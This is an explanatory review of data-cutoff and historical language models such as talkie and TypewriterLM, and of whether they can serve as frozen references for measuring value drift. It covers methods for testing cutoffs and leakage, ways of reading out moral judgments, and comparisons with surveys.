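Levine and colleagues first turned historical etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and fable collections into questions and answers. This didn't make talkie good enough at following instructions, so they had it answer a range of new prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers and trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6.

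The talkie team says that using Claude as a judge in training "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in listicles, the numbered lists of popular web articles. Those are easy to spot, but it would be harder to notice if Claude also preferred answers that were gentler, more balanced or more critical of empire than a writer of 1930 would have been. The chat version of talkie therefore combines text from before 1931 with the preferences of an AI from 2026, which a frozen reference should exclude. The base model has not gone through this stage, so it is safer for measuring values. The team hopes to use its own historical models as judges in future.

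TypewriterLM's makers tried to prevent the problem with a rule about words. Every answer in the training examples has to come from a passage written before 1913. If $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage $p$, and $A$ is a short list of grammatical words such as "the", "this" and "thou", then an answer may use only words from

$$V(p) \cup A.$$

Numbers must also appear in the passage. A program discards any answer that breaks the rule, with small allowances for word endings and scanning errors.

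The first set of examples had 1,000 question-and-answer pairs and, later, 30 longer dialogues. Half of the dialogues came from catechisms and from writers such as Lucian and Dickens. The other half came from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864, with the replies copied word for word. To build a larger set, Luo and colleagues trained their own base model to write questions that fitted historical answers, which yielded 287,860 usable pairs.

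Modern models still had a part in this. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 pairs, though people reviewed them, and AI judges ranked the candidate answers and filtered the larger set. The model that wrote the later questions had also learned from Claude's. The rule controls vocabulary, but a modern judge can still favour passages that read well today. Even so, the rule is much stricter than talkie's procedure and seems to reduce performance little. On three of four measures of instruction following, the TypewriterLM version trained on the larger set did not differ significantly from talkie.

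### Testing the cutoff

The simplest way to test a cutoff is to measure how improbable the model finds descriptions of later events. Researchers call this surprise. Training already uses a penalty of $-\log p$ for each token, and adding up these penalties over a piece of text gives its negative log-likelihood, or NLL. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Dividing by $\ln 2$, about 0.693, converts nats into bits, and dividing by the length of the text in bytes (roughly one per English letter) makes long and short texts comparable:

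$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes}}.$$

If a description is 100 bytes long and its penalties add up to 90 nats, its surprise is $90/(0.693 \times 100)$, or about 1.30 bits per byte. Bytes are a fairer unit than tokens because each model's tokenizer splits the same sentence into a different number of tokens.

Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The talkie base model averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 and 1.60. Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed no such rise over the same centuries. At talkie's averages, a 100-byte description of a later event takes about 47 more bits to encode than one of an earlier event, so the model assigns it a probability roughly a hundred trillion times lower.

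Levine and colleagues had found a similar rise with nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times*. The rise was steepest for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. Neither result rules out leaks, because later events involve new names and words, which would raise the average even if the model had read about a few of them.

Luo and colleagues therefore also tested the models' recall of events. They removed events whose description contained a year and those that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could not date and explain, which left 1,744. Each model had to explain what the event was and when it happened, and Gemini graded the answers. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail. The table gives the percentage of events that each model recalled.

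| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, small example set | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, large example set | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
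| GPT-1900, chat version | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The chat version of talkie showed some knowledge of about nine of 1,025 later events, and TypewriterLM of about seven of 1,168 (0.6%). These counts may understate the leakage, because the models also fail to recall most of what they were supposed to learn. TypewriterLM with the larger example set recalled only 20.3% of the earlier events by the relaxed standard. If it recalls leaked events equally well, the 0.6% suggests that its training text covered about 3% of the later events ($0.6/20.3$). The same calculation gives a little under 2% for talkie. The true shares could well be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall, although some of the correct details may have been lucky guesses.

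Liu tested Lüshi-1840's surprise on year-by-year histories that scholars compiled after 1840, covering events before and after that date. Relative to a modern model, Lüshi-1840's surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For modern general-purpose models, the ratio was about 1.00.

Liu then trained smaller models with and without court records and other books from after the cutoff. These additions made up only 2.7% of the text but lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two models began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records begin. The surprise measured for Lüshi-1840 also starts to rise around then, because the court chronicles that dominate its Qing material end in 1820 and the next one was not compiled until 1856. The model's effective cutoff is therefore nearer 1820 than 1840.

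None of these tests revealed the modern notes and late books that Liu had found by searching the corpus. A model can train on a good deal of text from a period and still not know the period's events. This is a serious problem for anyone studying values, and Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into TypewriterLM without their tests detecting them. Values are harder to date than events, since mild disapproval of corporal punishment could come from an 1890 text or a 1960 preface. The best protection is to let other people search the training text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a Polish collection of 3.1 billion words from before 1918 with models trained on it, makes public its text, the date and source of each document, and lists of what was excluded.

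### Why not tell a modern model to forget?

Telling a current model to answer as if it knew nothing after 2021 is much cheaper than training a model only on earlier text, but such instructions often fail when later events affect the answer indirectly. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested them on three models, including GPT-4o, in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*. The instructions worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who is president, and about 70% of the time for words that had acquired new meanings. The success rate fell to 19.2% when the later event influenced the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, as was then planned. If it gives 2021, it is using information about the pandemic.

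Models that reason before answering did much better on these hidden causes, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding up to 72% of the time. Better instructions also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models first restate their cutoff and then recall relevant facts from before it. On slightly different questions with stricter scoring, this raised GPT-4o's success rate on hidden causes from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it only to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up facts from after the cutoff. Today's stronger models may do better.

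Even a perfect score would not show that the cutoff holds for values. A researcher can see when the model fails the Olympics question because it has a correct answer, but nobody knows how a model with no knowledge of the years since 2021 would judge an employer who reads staff messages. Whatever the tested model learned from later text about privacy, work and AI is spread over all its parameters, and much of it has no date attached. Göttlich and colleagues compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot un-know the war and the Holocaust that followed.

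### Stated and effective cutoffs

Another shortcut is to use an ordinary model whose developer states a cutoff before ChatGPT's release. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that stated cutoffs are often far from a model's effective cutoff, the date its knowledge of a particular source reflects. They estimated the effective cutoff by giving a model versions of the same documents from different months, such as successive revisions of Wikipedia articles, and finding the month whose versions it predicted best.

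A model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one, because a new crawl of the web contains many old pages and old copies of articles. For a frozen reference, this only makes the date less precise. An effective cutoff later than the stated one is more dangerous. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date, and that the date may cover only pretraining, in which case developers may have collected the preference data for post-training later.

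A model's refusal to answer questions about later events is weak evidence of its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which compares stated cutoffs with measured ones, found that xAI's Grok 4 began refusing questions about events at roughly the point where its knowledge ran out, in late 2024, but a developer can train a model to refuse at any date. The release date is more reliable, because a model can't have been trained on text written after its file was published. Anyone who still has a copy of a model from the summer of 2022, with a matching hash, has good evidence that it contains nothing influenced by ChatGPT.

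### Models that stop near 2022

The best-known data-cutoff models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1930, so they are poor baselines for measuring the influence of AI. If overseers today disagree with talkie about divorce, the reason could be anything that has happened in the nearly a century since its cutoff. Most newer releases, such as Liu's model and *Wieszcz-XIX*, cover earlier periods or other languages. Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger talkie, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. It does not seem to have appeared, and *Chronologic* was still testing the 13-billion-parameter version in September. The larger model would also have had an early cutoff.

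Most existing models with suitable cutoffs were built for research on the stock market. If a model predicts the 2008 crash in a test on old news, its training data may have included accounts of the crash, so finance researchers want a separate model for each year. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained models with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The text-generating models in this set, called ChronoGPT, have 1.5 billion parameters each. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024.

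*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest data-cutoff models. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The December 2022 copy could have been trained on a month of text from after ChatGPT's release, so the December 2021 copy is the last safe choice. It also predates the GPT-3.5 models.

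A recent cutoff is easier to enforce than an old one. The text was digital from the start, so it has no scanning errors. Yan and colleagues sort web pages by the day a crawler saved them. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot contain anything from 2016. They also measured each model's surprise on company news headlines and found that it began to rise at the model's cutoff.

Their experiments also suggest that later text changes a model's judgments as well as its factual knowledge. They asked models to classify headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The 2024 model's answers predicted the next day's returns better than answers from models whose training data ended the year before each headline. The 2024 model had probably learned how some of these stories turned out, and this affected its answers even though nobody asked it about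 outcomes. The same problem arises when someone wants to know how a case looked in 2021 and uses a model that has read about the outcome.

The instruction-following versions need the same caution as talkie's. Kelly and colleagues took recent collections of coding, mathematics and formatting exercises and removed the examples that mention later events. The remaining examples still reflect a modern idea of a good answer. Yan and colleagues adopted a rule about source words much like TypewriterLM's, but they used a recent Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write the questions and answers.

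All of these models are weak by current standards. On seven tests of common sense and reading, Kelly and colleagues' 2024 copy averaged 58%, while Google's Gemma 3, an ordinary model of about the same size, averaged 69%. After post-training, the 2024 copy scored only 31% on a test of following simple instructions, such as keeping to a length limit. Models this small may manage a one-sentence question about the death penalty, but they could hardly follow a long contract dispute between AI agents, which is closer to what overseers have to judge.

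Some older open models are larger. Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, has up to 12 billion parameters. It came out in 2023, but its training text, a collection called the Pile, dates from 2020, and outsiders can examine it. Meta released OPT, with up to 175 billion parameters, in May 2022. BLOOM, which is about as large and covers 46 human languages, followed that July. Both came out too early to be influenced by ChatGPT. However, the makers of these three models were not trying to build a record of a particular time, and they did not choose the text to represent what people thought.

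A stronger model with a 2021 cutoff would have to be trained for the purpose, and there is plenty of text for it. FineWeb, the web collection that Kelly and colleagues used, holds 15 trillion English tokens from 2013 to 2025, much of it from before 2022. The makers of talkie, by comparison, estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. For a reference close to 2022, the main obstacle is therefore the cost of training a large model that would be out of date from the start.

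## How are value judgments read out, and do they match what people of the time thought?

Even with a perfect cutoff, neither an archive nor a model comes with a list of its period's values. Old surveys contain answers to set questions, but with text, researchers have to turn words or probabilities into a statement such as "people in 1930 thought that murderers should hang", and every way of doing this introduces its own errors.

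### Word lists and embeddings

The simplest method is to count words. A researcher lists words that express a value, such as "duty" and "obedience", and tracks how often they occur from decade to decade. This takes little work and is easy to check, but a sermon in praise of obedience and a pamphlet against it both add to the same count. Words also change meaning, and the mix of books in a corpus changes, as it did in Google's when scientific writing grew.

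Word embeddings take account of context. An embedding represents a word as a list of a few hundred numbers, which a program adjusts until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the words have little to do with each other. To estimate the moral standing of divorce in the 1920s, a researcher could train embeddings on text from that decade and compare "divorce" with "sinful" and "virtuous". If the similarities were 0.35 and 0.20, divorce would seem closer to sin. But "divorce" would also end up near "sinful" if reformers kept insisting that it wasn't sinful. Opposites cause trouble too, since "good" and "bad" occur in much the same sentences and therefore have similar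 embeddings.

Devereaux (2026), in *Success Without Measure*, objects that such methods can work well technically without measuring anyone's psychology, because the steps that turn texts into scores also determine what evidence people use to judge the scores. For example, someone might check an obedience list by reading the highest-scoring books and find that obedience comes up a lot. This confirms that the list finds books about obedience, but is very little evidence of whether their readers valued it.

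### A modern model as the reader

A current language model can classify a whole editorial by whether its writer approved of the death penalty, and it handles negation, quotation and irony far better than a word list does. But it applies a present-day sense of what counts as approval or cruelty, which reintroduces the present judgment that a frozen reference is meant to keep out. The model may classify a writer of 1890 who recommended "moderate" flogging as a defender of brutality, though readers at the time might have taken him for a reformer.

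Some of the differences are very hard to notice, and neither human readers nor AI judges can be expected to catch them all. *Chronologic* quotes an 1888 medical textbook: "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A current model, asked what makes blood flow, names the heart's contraction and relaxation as the "primary driver". All these words existed in 1888, but "real cause" implies that there is only one cause, while "primary driver" allows for others.

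Experts on the period also find the task difficult. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had three such experts judge whether AI-written passages were plausible for a writer of 1914. After some practice, the experts agreed 79.4% of the time. They called about two-thirds of the passages plausible, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.554, where 1 is perfect agreement. One question they struggled with was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

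A program that dates prose by its style still placed GPT-4o's writing in the twenty-first century after the model had been given twenty sample passages from 1905 to 1914. But when Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o-mini by training it further on such passages, the program could hardly distinguish its style from that of genuine ones. Other experts, asked to pick the genuine passage from four unlabelled ones, chose it in 56% of cases and the fine-tuned model's imitation in 30%, so people could still often detect a difference that the program did not.

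A partial remedy is to use a modern model only to find relevant passages, and to check its labels against reactions from the time, such as angry replies to an editorial it labeled.

### The probability of a verdict

With a data-cutoff model, a researcher can do without a reader and compare the probabilities of two verdicts directly. Suppose someone gives the base model the words "To hang a man for murder is" and finds log-probabilities of −4.0 for "wrong" and −4.7 for "right". The odds are

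$$\frac{p(\text{wrong})}{p(\text{right})}=\frac{e^{-4.0}}{e^{-4.7}}=e^{0.7}\approx 2.0.$$

The two probabilities are only 1.8% and 0.9%, so the model would continue with something else about 97% of the time. It may well give a higher probability to "just", or to "a", as in "a solemn duty". The 2-to-1 ratio therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of people opposed hanging. Adding up the probabilities of many words on each side makes the comparison fairer, although somebody has to choose the words.

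Some words are also more common than others. If the same model gives −5.0 for "wrong" and −4.4 for "right" after a neutral opening such as "What he did is", then "right" is already more likely before hanging is mentioned. Subtracting the neutral difference gives $0.7-(-0.6)=1.3$, which raises the odds in favor of "wrong" to about 3.7 to 1. Another neutral opening would give another correction, so a careful researcher would try several and report the spread. None of this helps if the sentence continues "wrong, according to the sentimentalists", because the word then expresses a view that the writer rejects.

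Even after every correction, the odds show how likely a wording is in print, not what share of people held the view. Writers seldom defend what everyone around them accepts. If almost nobody in a period questioned hanging, its texts could contain few sentences calling it right and more calling it wrong, written by the handful of people who opposed it.

### Sampled answers

The most natural method is to ask a question many times and count the answers. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 1 the model draws each token with exactly the probability it has computed, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest one. If 15 out of 25 answers at temperature 1 call hanging just, the estimate is 60%, with a standard error of

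$$\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/25}\approx 0.10,$$

or ten percentage points. Ten thousand samples would make this error tiny, but they would still be ten thousand answers from one model, which is quite different from ten thousand interviews.

It is also unclear whose views the answers represent. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tried talkie before its release, reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) that he asked 100 copies of the model what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the cutoff. When he asked 70 copies for their profession, age and home, the answers described mostly men, surprisingly often in London, with occupations such as physician or journalist.

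Breen attributes some of this to post-training on etiquette manuals, one of them from 1859, which gave the chat version late Victorian manners. The apparent date also depends on the method. When the questions in *Chronologic* specified a year, the chat version wrote in a style that was on average about 13 years too late. The wording of a question about hanging may therefore affect which decades' judgments the model gives.

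### Standing in for a past population

Behavioural scientists Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* that models trained on old writing could take part in surveys and experiments in place of people who are no longer alive. Michael Varnum explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* that psychologists otherwise have to rely on indirect evidence, such as divorce records and the language of books. He was encouraged by a study that repeated 70 survey experiments with simulated participants, whose results correlated at about 0.9 with those of real people.

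That study simulated modern people, and a current model has trained on an enormous amount of text by and about them, possibly including reports of the experiments themselves. Varnum knew of nobody who had yet given modern surveys to a historical model. He called the bias towards educated elites "a really vexing challenge" and suggested weighting the answers using what psychologists know about social class. Such weights would assume that class affected people's views in 1850 as it does now, which is one thing a researcher would want to find out.

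In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), Thierry Poibeau argues that historical language models represent the structure of the surviving archives, not past minds or populations. He proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about text, discourse and populations. In the case of hanging, a claim about text would be that "just" is a more likely continuation than "wrong". A claim about discourse would be that newspapers treated abolition as an eccentric cause. A claim about a population would be that most adults wanted murderers to hang, which text can't establish without outside evidence about the people who wrote nothing.

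Many supporters of historical models accept much of this. Göttlich and colleagues call them "algorithmic condensations of historically contingent archives", and *TimeCapsule* (2026) treats talk of what such a model knows as a metaphor for patterns in nineteenth-century text. Breen is enthusiastic about talkie but thinks it can't replace historical sources. He would rather use such models to explore what people of a period took for granted, such as which authorities they cited and what they asserted without argument.

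Checking overseers may not require knowing what a whole population thought. If overseers now routinely accept a kind of justification that hardly anyone offered in print in 2021, that would be worth knowing whatever the majority who published nothing thought at the time. But detecting such a change requires a model that represents the writing of its period well.

### How well models represent period writing

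*Chronologic*, by Ted Underwood and colleagues, is the most thorough test of this so far. Its 866 questions are about English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, and the answers come from 187 texts, including diaries, trial records, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man and books published in Bombay and Tokyo. The team avoided famous authors because commercial models may have memorised their work.

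Most of the harder questions specify a writer as well as a date. One asks how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the rise of Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves, well before Macaulay's famous memorandum. A wrong option, taken from an 1882 report for the colonial government, credits Macaulay. Both views are authentic to the period, so a general impression of how people wrote then is not enough to choose between them.

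Underwood's team scored models in two ways. One was likelihood scoring, which compares the probability a model gives to the genuine answer with the probabilities it gives to three to seven wrong ones, without the model writing anything. The team summarised the result as a Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

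In free generation, the model writes its own answer. On the writing tasks, an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares that answer with the genuine and wrong ones, two at a time. A statistical model similar to the one behind chess ratings converts the wins and losses into a score, scaled so that a genuine answer averages 90.

| Model | Brier score | Writing tasks: genuine answer rated likeliest (%) | Writing tasks: score for own answer |
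|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 0.1574 | 24.9 | 12.6 |
| talkie, chat version | 0.1593 | 23.8 | 32.9 |
| talkie's web-trained twin, base | 0.1627 | 13.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | not tested | not tested | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Of all the models tested, talkie's base model did best by likelihood. The comparison with its twin is the most informative, because the two differ mainly in their training text. Their scores differ by only 0.0053, and all the models' scores are mediocre. For comparison, a model that divided its probability evenly among five options would score 0.16, if the squared errors are averaged over the options. The gap is clearer in fill-in-the-blank questions, where talkie rated the genuine answer most likely 39.5% of the time and the twin only 18.2%. Post-training also lowered talkie's accuracy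 on questions of knowledge and inference, from 44.0% in the base model to 25.1% in the chat version.

The order reverses in free generation, where OpenAI's newest models score more than twice as high as talkie. The task helps explain this, because a good written answer requires a model to follow a complicated instruction and produce a single fitting passage. A frontier model can reason at length before it answers and use what later historians wrote about the period. Reasoning models could also pick out the genuine answer over their own weak one 71% to 84% of the time, so they have some ability to criticise drafts. By contrast, talkie is small and struggles even to follow the instructions for filling a gap in a sentence.

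Likelihood scoring tests whether a model assigns genuine period writing a higher probability than the alternatives, so it requires none of these skills. Modern training lowers a model's score here, because the model can assign a wrong answer in modern phrasing a higher probability than a right one in old phrasing. Part of talkie's lead therefore probably comes from matching the period's style, which would be of little use for measuring values.

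When a model serves as a fixed reference point, accurate probabilities matter more than good prose, because one convincing Victorian answer doesn't show how common that answer was. Underwood's team suggests that researchers with a better model could, for example, measure how the probability of advice from a 1910 conduct book varies with the date, country and genre named in the prompt. They conclude that no model they tested provides a firm basis for this yet.

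The free-generation scores also depend on how reliable the judging is. Six people compared 90 pairs of answers, chosen to include many close calls. They agreed with one another in 66.7% of cases and with the automated ranking in 68.9%, where chance would give 50%. This suggests the AI judge is about as reliable as a human reader, though human readers weren't very reliable on these pairs.

When imitating old writing, frontier models still exaggerate how it differs from present norms. They use "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them, and they make female characters excessively pious. Anyone who used these imitations to measure moral change would overestimate it.

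### Comparing talkie with the earliest polls

*Chronologic* compares a model's text with other text. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) also compares talkie's verdicts with opinion polls. It uses twelve survey questions, eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey, on contested subjects such as contraception, spanking, euthanasia and interracial marriage.

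The researchers turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral vocabulary, so that the judgment had to come from the model. In 1936 Gallup had asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version began "A married woman taking a paying job" and stopped after "is". The model completed the sentence with a one-word verdict, then gave a reason in a separate step. For each item, the researchers drew 25 samples at temperature 1, plus one answer that used the most likely token at each step, and counted the side most verdicts favoured as the model's judgment. The samples were split between both sides on two items, euthanasia and spanking. The answer selected for the death penalty was "justifiable", which matched the majority view in Gallup's 1936 poll.

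Small changes in wording could change what the model judged. It took "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" to be about childbirth, so the researchers added "deliberately". Otherwise, they might have counted praise for childbirth as approval of abortion. When they asked for a reason with "because", the model repeated its verdict, but "The reason is that" solved the problem. GPT-5.5, which they used for comparison, avoided taking a position in 94 of 300 answers until they restricted its choices.

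talkie's verdict was on the same side as the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup items. Someone who tossed a coin for each item would match at least five with probability

$$\frac{\binom{8}{5}+\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8}}{2^8}=\frac{56+28+8+1}{256}=\frac{93}{256}\approx 36\%.$$

Yakura and colleagues also report the result without the abortion item, because the 1962 poll asked about particular cases and their sentence did not. That leaves five matches out of seven, and coin flips would match at least five 23% of the time. With all eight items, at least seven would have to match for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

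The polls also came too late to test properly whether the model reflects opinion in 1930. The Gallup questions date from the mid-1930s to 1969, so the earliest is about five years later than talkie's cutoff and the latest almost forty. If the model and a poll disagree, the model may misrepresent 1930, or people may have changed their minds during the Depression and the war. For the same reason, a match could be a coincidence. Yakura and colleagues accept this and treat the agreement as evidence only about the model's "voice". Their paper is also inconsistent about whether the model had been trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear which version of talkie gave these verdicts.

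### Talking to the model changed people's view of the past

The comparison with polls was a side check in an experiment with 240 people in the United States and Britain. People tend to believe that morality has declined, although surveys repeated over many years show little sign of it. Yakura and colleagues tested whether contact with a historical model would weaken this belief. They randomly assigned 121 people to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants chatted with their model and guessed how it would complete four of the sentences. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good today, and how much people did about 100 years ago.

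Among people who talked to talkie, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66. Among those who talked to GPT-5.5, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group. In the talkie group, the perceived decline over the century shrank from 0.80 points to almost zero. This reduction was 0.79 points larger than in the GPT-5.5 group, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations of the individual changes ($d=0.56$).

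The cutoff may not fully explain the effect. Participants knew that they were talking to a historical model, which also differed from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability. talkie's web-trained twin would have been a closer comparison. talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve items, and the talkie group often asked about women's rights, race and homosexuality, topics on which most people now judge the past most harshly. They may have rated the people of the 1920s as less kind because of what talkie wrote about interracial marriage. The second rating came within minutes, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts. Participants showed little sign of reconsidering their own values ($d=0.12$).

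The result shows a risk in using a data-cutoff model as a reference. An overseer who chats with talkie to find out how far their own views have moved is exposed to the influence of another AI. Given the weak match with the polls, we also can't say whether the participants' new picture of the past was more accurate than the old one. It would be safer for someone else to question the model using a fixed procedure, and for overseers to give their own judgments before any contact with it.

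### Why a 2022 cutoff would be easier to check

Researchers can't go back and poll people in 1930, but they ran many surveys in the years before ChatGPT. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) collects 10,360 pairs of results from the World Values Survey and the similar International Social Survey Programme. Each pair consists of the same question, asked in the same country in an earlier and a later year, with at least 500 respondents each time. The data cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022.

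The comparison covers the full range of answers and measures distance by how many people would have to change their answer, and by how many steps, for the two sets to match. In Bangladesh, for example, the surveys asked whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern the country.

| Answer | 1996 (%) | 2018 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 |
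| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 |

Adding up the shares from the top gives 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9 for 1996, and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2 for 2018. The distance is the average gap between them,

$$\frac{12.1+32.2+31.3}{3}\approx 25.2\%,$$

or about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Saha and colleagues class anything from 0.20 up as a very strong shift. Yet "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a comparison of the leading answers would have registered no change. The same was true of 68.2% of the pairs in which opinion had moved. A test that records only which side is ahead, like the one with eight Gallup items, can therefore miss a lot.

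Saha and colleagues asked six modern models to estimate the survey percentages for each country and year, a method that earlier research had found works better than repeatedly asking for single answers. Even so, in 80% to 87% of the pairs of years where opinion had shifted, a model's estimates for both years were closer to the survey from the same one of the two years. For large shifts, the models estimated the direction of change better than its size. They got the direction right 82% to 94% of the time for family and life priorities, but only about half the time for democracy and social inequality. Adding the year to the question made about as many estimates worse as better.

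So asking a 2026 model isn't a reliable way to find out how people would have answered in 2021. None of the six models was a data-cutoff model, so the results don't show whether one would do better, but the same surveys could be used to test this.

Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) give some reason for optimism in *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*. They adapted language models to online news, television or radio, and the models' responses predicted how Americans answered national surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence. The predictions were more accurate for people who followed the media closely, as one would expect if text best represents the people who consume it. However, both subjects were constantly in the news. A model might predict answers much less well for questions that are not, such as whether it is wrong to lie to a dying friend.

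A proper test of a model with a cutoff at the end of 2021 could go like this.

1. Researchers search the training text for published results of the surveys they plan to use, and remove them. Otherwise the model may simply repeat the published figures.
2. They choose the wording, the lists of verdict words and any corrections on half of the questions, and then leave the procedure alone.
3. They apply it to the other half and compare the estimates with surveys from the last years before the cutoff, for the whole population and for groups such as older people or those without a degree.
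4. They check whether the model does better than simply copying the previous survey.

The last step would be hard to pass, because opinion moved by less than 0.10 in 79% of the pairs in *ChronoCulture*, so an old survey is often a good guide to a newer one. But the large number of questions would make the result much clearer than talkie's. With 100 yes-or-no questions, the probability of getting 59 or more matches by luck alone is about 4%. Living people can also help spot mistakes. The experts who struggled with 1914 were all alive in 2021, though what they have learned since will have affected their memories of that year.

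Existing models with cutoffs near 2022 may be too small to do well. Even a good result would apply most directly to the kinds of questions pollsters had asked. If a model did well on those, its answer about a case no survey covered, such as a contract signed by an AI agent, would be more believable, but nobody could check it against an answer from the time.

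## Can a frozen reference separate drift caused by AI from ordinary moral change?

A frozen reference can't do this on its own. The gap between a record from 2022 and an overseer's judgments in 2027 includes the effect of AI, but also everything else that changed people's minds in those five years, and any difference in how researchers measured the two. In symbols,

$$\text{gap} = m + a + \varepsilon,$$

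where $m$ is ordinary moral change, $a$ is the effect of AI and $\varepsilon$ is the error from unequal measurement. Researchers observe only the total. A gap of 15 points fits a large AI effect with no ordinary change, and it fits the reverse just as well.

The term $\varepsilon$ is easy to overlook, but it includes differences caused by how values are measured. If pollsters interviewed people at home in 2022 and overseers fill in a web form in 2027, some of the gap between their answers may come from the change in method. An archive or a data-cutoff model reflects what writers published, so comparing it with living people's answers could make $\varepsilon$ larger than the other two terms combined.

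### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In 2022 researchers ask 1,000 adults whether an employer may let software read its staff's messages, and 40% approve. In 2027 they ask the same question in the same way, and 55% of 1,000 AI users and 49% of 1,000 unexposed people approve. Suppose we also know, though no survey could measure this, that ordinary moral change added 6 points in both groups, spillover added 3 points in both, and using AI added another 6 among the users. The true effect of AI on its users is therefore 9 points.

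| Method | Calculation | Estimated AI effect | Sampling error (95%) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | 55 − 40 | 15 | ±4.3 | Without AI, opinion would have stayed where it was |
| Living comparison | 55 − 49 | 6 | ±4.4 | The groups would otherwise agree, and AI has not influenced the unexposed people |
| Trend extrapolation | 55 − 45 | 10 | ±4.3 | Without AI, the earlier trend would have continued |

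The frozen reference overstates AI's effect by 6 points because it counts ordinary change as part of that effect. The living comparison understates it by 3 points because spillover has also raised approval among unexposed people, and subtracting their change removes that part of AI's effect. The living comparison also requires both groups to have started with the same approval rate. If 43% of future AI users and 37% of the others had approved in 2022, a 6-point gap would have existed before anyone used a chatbot.

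For the trend estimate, suppose approval had been rising by one point a year before 2022. Five more years at that rate would give 45%. This estimate is only one point off because ordinary change happened to be only slightly faster than before, which nobody could have known in advance.

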